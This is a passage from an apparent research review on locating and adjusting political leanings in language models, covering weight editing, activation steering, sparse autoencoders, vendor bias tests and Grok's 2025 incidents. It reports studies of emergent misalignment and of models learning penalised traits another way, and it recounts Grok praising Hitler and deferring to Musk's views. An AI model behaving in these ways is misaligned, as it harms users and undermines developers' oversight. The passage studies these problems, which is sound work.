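ROME then makes the model output something false, such as a different city. It adds a rank-1 correction to the neurons' output weights in a single layer, by default layer 6 of GPT-J's 28. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each at nine layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing is a good guide to where to edit, a fact it places at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite there than a fact it places at layer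 18.

Hase and colleagues found that edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located a fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that people normally edited, yet edits at layer 6 had an average success score of 99%. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

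ROME worked so well (above 96% at every layer they tried except the last) that there was little variance left for tracing to explain. But the result also held for editing methods and goals where success varied more. They tried four methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The edited layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when they made the editing task as similar as possible to tracing, by training the model to give the right answer to a noised prompt, but that task has little practical use.

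They suggested that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information about the Space Needle builds up from layer to layer, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They found this puzzling because reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, and they did not test the explanation.

Causal tracing often found a fact concentrated in a few layers, and none of this shows that facts are spread evenly. The experiment undermines the inference that, because a layer's activations carry a fact, its weights are the ones to edit. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap with politics, where late attention heads that were excellent for reading partisanship were nearly useless for steering it.

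### From facts to attitudes

Editing has improved since 2023. Barez and colleagues report in their survey that ROME and its successor MEMIT substantially damaged models' general abilities, and that newer methods such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced this damage. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because AlphaEdit still uses causal tracing to choose where to edit, and an edit that works at the traced layer might have worked just as well elsewhere. Barez and colleagues treat localisation as a useful first step, but warn that a component with a strong effect on a behaviour may be only a small part of what produces it.

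It is less clear whether any of this applies to political leanings. Hase and colleagues used short English prompts with one correct completion, tested nothing larger than GPT-J, and caution that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. An edit to a fact about the Space Needle can target what the model associates with the Space Needle, but a leaning is an average over answers to questions about taxes, abortion, policing and many other topics. Changing one answer would barely move the average, which is a reason to expect a leaning to involve more of the network than a fact does.

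There is also a reason to expect a leaning to be concentrated. A model could represent what sort of person is speaking and use that in all its answers. Changing this one property would then shift every political answer at once, and the property might be easier to find than any single fact. To test which view is right, researchers could repeat the 2023 experiment with opinions. They would fine-tune one layer at a time towards a party and check whether the layers where partisanship is easiest to read are also the ones where training shifts the answers most.

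### A disposition that is easier to find in activations than in weights

The closest evidence is about general misbehavior rather than politics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies models that misbehave on many kinds of questions after fine-tuning on bad advice about a single subject. It uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a tuned model with 48 layers and 5,120 activations per token between layers.

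Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf looked for directions in the model's activations that track how it represents the speaker's character. He had the model write a response, then ran that response through it twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful and cautious. Because the response was identical in both runs, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. He repeated this in four subject areas, including code and sports, and summarised the differences in each area as a set of four directions. Sets from different areas overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means identical and random sets would overlap by less than 0.001.

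He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while ablating all of these directions from its activations every time it processed a text. A second model judged its answers to unrelated questions, and he counted an answer as misaligned if it was both harmful and coherent.

| What Nadaf did | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projected the directions out of activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no projection, 27.5% with random directions |
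| Applied the same projection to the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% with no projection |
| Added the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning | up to 45.4% | no misalignment with a random direction |

The weight gradient is the list of adjustments that training is about to make. Projecting the chosen directions out of it prevents the trained weights from changing in ways that write directly along those directions. The model still learned its narrow task nearly as well as it did without the projection.

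The activation results strongly support localisation. Adding a few directions, fixed before the misbehaviour existed, could produce it, and removing them could prevent it, while random directions did neither. So a broad disposition can depend on a small set of directions. However, the projection also unintentionally stopped the model from learning even the narrow bad advice, and its score for following the training fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf acknowledges that he may have removed the model's capacity to play a bad character at all. That objection doesn't apply to the experiment in the last row, where he added the directions to a model that had never had the bad training.

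The persona directions matter a lot in the activations but little in the weight changes. Nadaf interprets this as a sign that the weight changes that install the disposition mostly lie elsewhere. For example, suppose an existing weight of 2 connects an earlier activation $x$ to one of the persona directions, so that the activation along that direction is $2x$. Even if training can't change the 2, it can change earlier weights so that $x$ goes from 0 to 1, which raises the activation along the direction from 0 to 2. Projecting the direction out of the activations removes that value regardless of which weights produced it.

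Editing the weights after fine-tuning failed too. Nadaf first tried to separate the lasting disposition from the model's ability to depict a bad character when asked, but his edit damaged the ability more than the disposition. He then subtracted the part of the fine-tuning that lay along the persona directions, which was 0.3% of the total weight change, and misalignment did not fall. Finally, he removed the directions from the weights that write into the activations and tested how hard he had to push the edited model to bring the bad behaviour back. Removing the disposition should have made a stronger push necessary, but the same push as before was enough. When he extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what he found lay in the space he had removed from those weights.

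These failures are evidence against the idea that a developer can find a direction in the activations and then delete the matching weights. They are weaker evidence that the disposition is spread evenly through the weights. All three edits translated the directions into weights in the same simple way, and Nadaf measured their effects by the probabilities the model gave to prepared answers, not by the text it wrote. He also found that fine-tuning concentrates its changes about a hundred times more heavily in a different, compact set of weight directions. Preventing training from changing the weights along those directions reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.541 on his scale, compared with 0.149 for a random set. However, the statistical evidence is borderline, and the model again lost much of its ability to play a bad character. He did not try editing that set after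 training, so a better choice of weights might have worked.

Timing also mattered. Projecting the directions out of a model that had already learned to misbehave removed only 36% of the misalignment, a partial success like Tam's. When other researchers penalised a bad trait during training without blocking it outright, the model learned it in another way. In one of these cases, which Nadaf cites, the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026).

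The experiment used one 14-billion-weight model trained on bad advice, so it is weak evidence about political leanings. Researchers could run a similar experiment on politics by fine-tuning a model on partisan text while projecting the partisan directions out of its activations, then checking whether its answers to other political questions still change.

### More than one correct explanation

Localisation researchers usually present one account of how a network does something. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one account meets the usual standards of evidence. They used networks small enough to let them check a huge number of candidate accounts.

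They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also get the same outputs through different intermediate steps, by checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepting either.

Méloux and colleagues deleted parts of the network, tested what remained, and found 85 different subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These subnetworks had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a sequence of logical steps. The researchers also started from two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each. They tested the matches causally by changing the intermediate values and checking that the output changed as predicted. They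 found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the ambiguity.

These are toy networks. The number of explanations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. A language model does an enormous number of tasks with the same weights, so it may have fewer alternative explanations, which would help the case for localisation. But it is also vastly larger, which may allow more of them.

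Defenders can also reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view, which holds that an explanation is adequate if it predicts a model's behaviour and lets people control it, even if other explanations would work as well. This seems right for steering, since a developer who wants less partisan text needs only one direction that works. Removing a leaning is harder, because it requires that nothing else in the network can produce it, and a successful steering experiment provides no evidence of that.

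### What sparse autoencoders can and can't show

If superposition is what makes activations hard to read, a natural response is to undo it. Sparse autoencoders, like the one Tam used, try to do this with a large set of components, often several times as many as the layer has dimensions. Training minimises

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i| ,$$

where $a$ stands for the layer's activations, $\hat a$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, $z_i$ is how strongly component $i$ is active, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using components. The first term rewards accuracy and the second pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero. If it works, a text that mixes conservative slant with formal tone activates one component for each, and a person can label them by looking at which texts activate them most.

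Barez and colleagues report that many autoencoder components are much easier to interpret than single neurons, and that altering some of them changes a model's behaviour. But two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their components. Common, clear components tend to appear in both, while rare ones vary. It is therefore risky to treat a particular component as the place where a model stores its view of, say, trade unions.

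A component can also fail to respond to cases that its label covers. In one example from the survey, a component for words starting with S doesn't respond to "short" because a separate component for that word responds instead. Similarly, a component for Republican arguments might not respond to a text about Obamacare if the autoencoder has a component just for Obamacare. An examiner who watched only the general component would then miss the slant.

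An autoencoder's reconstruction isn't exact either, so it only approximates the network. A related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, approximates the neurons in every layer. When researchers used one to replace all the neurons of an 18-layer network, the network's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. If an examiner searches an autoencoder for a partisan component and finds none, the network may still contain partisan computation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Barez and colleagues make this argument about deception, but it applies equally to a developer's claim that a model has no hidden politics.

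The survey recommends treating a component found with these tools as a hypothesis and testing whether removing it removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether anything else changes. It also suggests that a probe may be more reliable when researchers already know which concept to look for, such as partisanship. Autoencoders are more useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

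They can also guide edits to weights, which is probably the best practical answer to the view that a leaning is spread out. The PISCES method uses an autoencoder to break down what each neuron writes into the activations, reverses the components tied to an unwanted concept, and puts the result back into the weights. According to the survey, it brings a model's accuracy on the concept down to near chance while preserving its general abilities, though such methods may leave remnants that certain prompts can still reach. A leaning is harder to target than a concept because, while a developer can erase all information about making bombs, a politically balanced model must still be able to describe what conservatives and progressives think about taxes.

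Other researchers want to change the networks so that their components are easier to separate. Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model together with its autoencoder while forcing the components' directions to be perpendicular, which gives each set of activations only one decomposition. In the two-dimensional example, that would mean giving up one of the three properties or adding a third activation. A developer who controls the training can use this method, but it doesn't help an examiner who has to assess an existing model.

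## The case for adjusting and testing without looking inside

Companies that sell chatbots decide how the model should handle political subjects, change its training data, ratings or instructions, measure the answers, and repeat until they are satisfied with the results. They can do this while researchers still disagree about where a leaning is located in the model's directions and weights.

A bias is an average over a model's answers, so testing those answers directly measures what the developer wants to change. Training also finds the weight changes automatically, so the procedure is the same whether the bias lies along one direction or involves every layer. Hase and colleagues' editing experiments lend this approach some support, because knowing where a model stored a fact hardly helped them predict which edits would work. But the developer sees only the answers to the test questions,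 and often can't tell which of several changes produced an improvement.

### One turn of the cycle

The cycle starts with a description of the behaviour the developer wants. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several aims for its chatbot: to avoid giving unsolicited political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. Staff then turn such a list into test questions and a scoring guide, and score the current model as a baseline for later versions.

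Next they make a change, and the system prompt is the easiest thing to change. Anthropic put the aims above into Claude's system prompt, and reports that the prompt can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models. The study also found that prompting could produce more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

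Changing the weights takes longer. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that come close to a written character trait, such as answering so that nobody could identify the speaker as conservative or liberal. It has trained models on traits like this since early 2024 and calls the process experimental.

Large training runs are expensive, so developers test ideas on a small scale. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Willison (2025), recalls that most ideas there began as small experiments and went into a bigger run if the results looked promising. Much of the work was adjusting the mix of training data and studying what happened.

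The developer then repeats the political test, checks that the model hasn't become worse at other things, releases it and watches how people use it. The developer uses their complaints when making the next version. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI described its own test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from American party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions, ranging from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The angry conservative one begins with the claim that the country is being invaded, and the angry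 liberal one refers to "racist border militarization".

GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's staff wrote reference answers to illustrate the standard they wanted, and even those don't score 0.

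OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on angry ones. Angry liberal questions biased the answers more than angry conservative ones did.

This score differs from the leaning $L$. A model that flatters angry liberals and angry conservatives equally would score badly on OpenAI's test, but its $L$ could be 0. The test is therefore better at catching a model that too readily goes along with its user than at showing which side the model favours.

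OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

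All these results are self-reported. OpenAI wrote the definition of bias, the questions and the reference answers, and GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested. OpenAI also left web search out of the test. In 2026 a spokesperson repeated the 0.01% figure to Fox News and added that the rate "continues to decline with newer models", but the statement included no scores for those models.

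### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's test, published a month after OpenAI's, gives a model pairs of requests on the same subject from opposing political positions, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers in each pair are equally helpful. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

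| Model | System prompt during the test | Even-handedness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI's | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's | 94% |
| GPT-5 | none | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta's | 66% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. If each pair counts as a pass or a fail, a score of 95% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{1350}}\approx 0.006,$$

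or 0.6 percentage points, so chance could easily produce the one-point gaps between neighbours near the top. Llama 4's gap is far too large for that. But the table doesn't show whether Llama's weights or its instructions were responsible, because four models had a system prompt and two had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences may affect the results.

The even-handedness measure also doesn't require balance within an answer, so a model can pass by writing two equally good one-sided essays. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its responses, and Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46%.

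These results are self-reported too, though Anthropic released the questions and grading instructions so that others can run the test. Anthropic also tried other graders, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. That shows consistency, but both models could be making the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

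Random error becomes a bigger problem when a developer repeats the cycle of adjusting and testing. Suppose staff try ten system prompts that make no difference, and score each on a test with a standard error of 0.6 points. The best prompt will score about 0.9 points too high by luck, and the staff will probably keep it. Testing that prompt on new questions would expose the mistake. Developers who reuse the same questions for months risk tuning the model to those questions.

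The detailed scores from both companies are for 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced.

### Grok before July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has spent years adjusting a chatbot's politics in public. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, dates the launch of Grok to November 2023 and describes Musk's aim as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. Grok soon disappointed him. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*, its answers have often struck Musk and his fans as too "woke" since the launch. TechCentral offers a different explanation, that a model trained on credible sources about climate change or vaccines will give accurate answers that sound left-wing to some people. None of these accounts describes any change to Grok's weights in response to the early complaints.

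In February 2025 the complaints were about Grok 3, which had new weights. *Grok Grok*, a commentary from that month, calls it "rather woke" and extremely hostile to Trump and Musk. Users then found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources accusing either man of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had added it without Musk's involvement, and xAI removed it.

In May, another change to the system prompt led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. The episode shows that a few words of instruction can affect answers to unrelated questions, though it is weak evidence about Grok's general leaning.

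In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use as training data, which would change the model's weights. Czopek found many false claims among the replies, including that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines killed millions of people. She doesn't report whether xAI trained on any of them.

### Two weeks in July

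Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed the system prompt again. The new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Users noticed a rightward shift. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, had called electing more Democrats "detrimental". When asked the same question about Republicans, Grok said that electing more of them "isn't inherently bad", in an exchange reproduced in thezvi's *No, Grok, No*.

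On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed this to an update late on 7 July that had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, rather than to the instructions from the weekend, which had looked like the obvious cause. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff tested the old instructions line by line and blamed three of them. These told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok echoed whatever extremism was already in a thread.

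xAI called these tests ablations, but its staff were removing lines of text and not parts of the network. It was still a sensible experiment, and one that needed no access to the model's internals. The published statement gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

The company also described the faulty update as "independent of the underlying language model", KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports. That fairly describes what had changed, but the weights may still have played a part, because a model with different training might have refused to echo a neo-Nazi however engaging it was instructed to be. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a training fault. He later blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated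 into praising Hitler*.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, so the weights changed in the same week. The new model had a problem of its own. When users asked for its opinion, it often searched for what Musk had said. xAI had not told it to do this. The company's explanation, which Willison quotes, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but knew that xAI had made it and went looking for the company's or Musk's view. xAI added a line requiring Grok to base its answers on independent analysis. It also announced that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025). For once, xAI had publicly separated a quick fix in the instructions from a slower one in the weights.

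On 13 July Musk wrote that a balanced model is hard to build because the internet has a vast amount of worthless left-wing text, a smaller amount of worthless right-wing text, and "not much in the middle" (reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). His complaint roughly matches OLMo's training data, in which Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. But the balance of the raw text doesn't determine how hard the resulting model is to change, because developers choose what goes into fine-tuning.

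### The New York Times replays the instructions

The best evidence about these changes comes from a September 2025 New York Times analysis. According to The Decoder, reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They used the API, which gives programmers direct access to the model, and placed xAI's old system prompts before the questions, one at a time.

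With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By the 11 July prompt, its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

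The reporters also tested a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, although an answer that resembles ChatGPT's might itself be somewhat left of centre.

If the reporters used the same model throughout, only the instructions changed, so they caused the shift. In that case, the public version's rightward slant in July came mostly from its system prompt. The analysis can't show what xAI did to the weights between May and July, because running an old prompt on a current model doesn't reproduce the old model.

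When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WBUR (2025) reports that the answer became low fertility rates, a subject Musk often raises. The change was too quick to involve much retraining, so xAI most likely gave Grok new instructions, which it could do in minutes.

Two months later, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test. Both results can be true, because a model can help both parties equally well with their essays and still take a side when someone asks it a direct question. A developer who relied on Anthropic's test alone could have missed the slant the Times found.

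### The 2026 versions

xAI promoted Grok 4.20, which it began releasing as a test version in early 2026, as "the only non-woke AI in existence". Fox News describes screenshots that Musk shared. Asked whether America is on stolen land, Grok answered no, while ChatGPT and Claude ended up at yes and Gemini called the matter complex. Grok also gave a flat no when asked whether Trump is racist, a question on which the other three would not give a one-word answer.

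Musk picked these examples to advertise the product, so they are poor evidence of its average leaning. The company's statement also doesn't distinguish new weights from new instructions. A later version, Grok 4.7, recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers about election races but mostly declined to choose when researchers turned off web search, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. If that result is reliable, much of the slant in those recommendations came from web search results.

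### Why Grok was hard to adjust

One reading of this history is that Grok's leaning was hard to adjust. From the start, Musk wanted a chatbot that wasn't left-leaning. He owned the company that trained it, yet he was still complaining in the summer of 2025. Grok's answers on social issues stayed left even when the instructions pushed right. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who pointed out that Grok went on criticising Musk every day.

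Most of the documented adjustments were to the system prompt, though, and retraining may still change a leaning that new instructions don't. The instructions told Grok to distrust the media and to be politically incorrect but didn't mention abortion or discrimination, so it isn't surprising that its answers changed more on some subjects than on others.

It's also possible that xAI didn't try hard at first. Musk called for training data more than a year and a half after the launch, and many of the known fixes before and after that were a line or two of text. This explanation fits the record well, but xAI publishes its system prompts and not its training data, so a serious early attempt to change the weights could have failed without outsiders hearing about it.

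A third reading is that xAI changed too many things at once to learn from the results. The events of July 2025 strongly support this. Within about ten days, the company rewrote Grok's instructions, accidentally restored old ones, replaced the model and rewrote the instructions again. On 15 July, according to The Decoder, it brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* raised the possibility that xAI had made other changes privately, and noted that Grok's answers to the same question vary anyway.

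The third reading explains the confusion in July, and weak early efforts may explain much of the delay before it. The claim that the leaning resisted retraining has the least support, because nobody outside xAI has seen a documented attempt to retrain it. So Grok's history is poor evidence for either side of the argument about where in the network a leaning is located.

### What a controlled comparison needs

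Suppose a company changes a model's weights and instructions in the same week, and the model's political leaning moves from −0.4 to 0.3, where −1 is left and 1 is right. Users see only the two combinations the company released, not the old weights with the new instructions or the new weights with the old instructions. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
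| --- | --- | --- |
| Old weights | −0.4 | 0 |
| New weights | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The total change is 0.7. Changing the instructions first adds 0.4, and the new weights then add 0.3. If the weights change first, they add only 0.1, and the new instructions then add 0.6. Both calculations are correct. The new weights make the model respond more strongly to the new instructions, so part of the change comes from combining them. Someone who saw only the starting and final scores, −0.4 and 0.3, couldn't tell whether both changes had an effect.

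Filling in all four cells requires the old weights, which outsiders usually lose access to once a company withdraws a model. Every cell also needs the same questions, and many answers to each, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Web search can change the answers even when the weights and instructions stay the same. After the July incident, Grok 4 searched the internet when users asked for its surname, found jokes the incident had prompted about "MechaHitler", and gave that as its name. Examiners should therefore turn search off or give every version the same saved pages.

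To find out which part of the training matters, a developer has to train several copies from the same starting point, changing one part of the training at a time. Each version needs more than one training run because chance also affects the result. A copy trained on the same amount of non-political text would show how much the political leaning shifts with further training of any kind. Experiments by Bhatia and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues varied the training data in this way, but on small open models.

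The same method could test whether a leaning resists adjustment. A developer could train one copy of the model on right-leaning examples and another on equally strong left-leaning ones, and measure how far each moves as the number of examples grows. If it took ten times as many examples to move the model right as to move it the same distance left, that would be evidence of resistance. A company like xAI could run this test on a small model before training a large one, but would still have to check that the large model behaves the same way.

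## Does steering change only the trait it is aimed at?

Steering changes a model's activations by an exact amount, but its effect on the model's text is much less precise. Tam's model invented quotations when she steered its political views, and researchers steering for other purposes have unintentionally changed models' political answers.

### Abortion and immigration in Claude

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure these effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers picked 29 of the millions of components in a sparse autoencoder, most of them with labels related to social bias or politics. They turned each component up and down on a scale from −20 to 20 and gave the model multiple-choice tests.

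At steering strengths between −5 and 5, the model's scores on two knowledge tests held up fairly well, and this range was about the same for all 29 components. Outside it, accuracy fell sharply. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of how the text changes. Asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unsteered model gave six endings, one with a male nurse. With a component labelled "gender bias awareness" set to 5, it gave one ending, with a female nurse, and commented that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it no longer wrote about the nurse and rambled about men in elementary teaching.

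Turning the "gender bias awareness" component up from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, though a developer might expect it to make the model fairer. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, even though the component doesn't necessarily respond to texts about age. The labels describe the texts that activate a component, and those texts are a poor guide to how it affects the output.

Steering with the political components also changed traits it was not aimed at. Over the same range, a pro-life component raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected, but also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A component for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers changed the immigration answers by only 3.9 points.

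This may have more to do with how the model associates opinions than with steering. Durmus also reports that a model prompted to be generally anti-abortion gave 70 points more anti-abortion answers and 35 points more anti-immigration ones than a model prompted to support abortion rights generally. Answers on immigration therefore shifted about half as much as answers on abortion with prompts, and 0.43 times as much with the pro-life component. People who oppose abortion also tend to want less immigration, and a model trained on their writing could link the two views whether a developer prompts it or steers it. This explanation works less well for gender and age.

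Some side effects of steering were beneficial. Turning up a component labelled "multiple perspectives" tended to lower the scores for all nine kinds of social bias tested, including age bias by 17%, without reducing the model's accuracy on that test. Anthropic still concluded that steering may not yet be reliable for making targeted changes.

### Opposite political shifts in different models

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared the side effects of steering Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods, which differ in how they find a direction and apply it. They tried to make the models refuse fewer harmful requests, make fewer things up and show less social bias. Then they measured the models' other behaviors, using 18 datasets in total. To test political leaning, they gave the model a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion and recorded how often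 it agreed with the left-leaning one.

They summarised the side effects of each push in one number, which they call entanglement:

$$E=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y'_d-y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering, and the sum covers only datasets that the push was not aimed at. Squaring stops a rise on one dataset from cancelling a fall on another. If three scores change by 0, 0.1 and −0.2, the average change is only −0.03, but $E$ is 0.13.

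Steering models not to contradict a text they had been given reduced contradictions in both Gemma and Llama, but it also moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. A developer who checked only one model's politics could not have predicted how the other's would change. When models were steered against made-up content, the shift in political answers ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right, depending on the model. The political test had 750 questions, so sampling error can't explain shifts that large.

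Side effects also varied by method. Two methods reduced unsupported claims in Llama by similar amounts, but one also reduced contradictions of a supplied text while the other increased them. Siu and colleagues conclude that side effects depend on the combination of method, model and target. They suggest that superposition is the reason, but they did not test this.

After steering, reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, while social behaviours such as flattering the user got worse by up to 76%. The usual tests of whether a steered model is still as capable would therefore have missed most of the damage.

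Two safeguards helped. By default, the researchers rejected any setting that changed the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled, and the political swings were larger. They also tried steering only on prompts that resembled the target cases. This generally gave a better trade-off than steering on every prompt without the filter, but when Llama was steered this way against contradictions, it still became more willing to answer harmful requests and much more openly biased.

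The models in these experiments were small and answered in at most 64 tokens without reasoning first, and political slant was only a side effect. Steering political slant directly might disturb other behaviour more or less than the steering in these experiments did.

### Predicting side effects in advance

If side effects vary this much, developers would want a table of them for the model they are steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built such tables for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They covered 67 behaviours, including empathy, thoroughness and refusal, and could reliably steer about 50 of them in each model.

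They steered each behaviour at five strengths and had the model write four answers at each strength to each of 96 prompts. Another model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is the slope of a straight line fitted to $j$'s scores, averaged over the prompts:

$$M_{ij}=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\sum(\alpha-\bar\alpha)\,s_{jp}(\alpha)}{\sum(\alpha-\bar\alpha)^2}.$$

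Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $\bar\alpha$ its average, $s_{jp}(\alpha)$ the score for behaviour $j$ on an answer to prompt $p$, and $P$ the number of prompts. The inner sums run over the 20 answers to one prompt. Suppose steering thoroughness at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 gives average empathy scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. Then the slope is 0.1, and the total effect over that range is 0.4. Ong and colleagues call the full table a cross-effect matrix.

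Steering one behaviour typically had a real effect on 22 to 33 others, between a third and a half of those tested. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range, while steering in a random direction moved scores by about 0.007. Many of these side effects are versions of the same change, because one pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. At one end of this pattern the model volunteered suggestions, explanations and examples, and at the other it kept its answers short.

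Steering one behaviour often affected a second behaviour differently from how steering the second affected the first. In 18% to 26% of cases where both effects were significant, they had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough.

Little overlap between two directions is not a safe sign that they will interfere little, though it is commonly treated as one. The overlap between thoroughness and uncertainty is the same whichever one is steered, so it can't predict that the effects they have on each other will have opposite signs. Even the best version of the overlap measure explained at most 23% of the variation. A direction's low overlap with the refusal direction also didn't show that steering along it would leave refusals unchanged.

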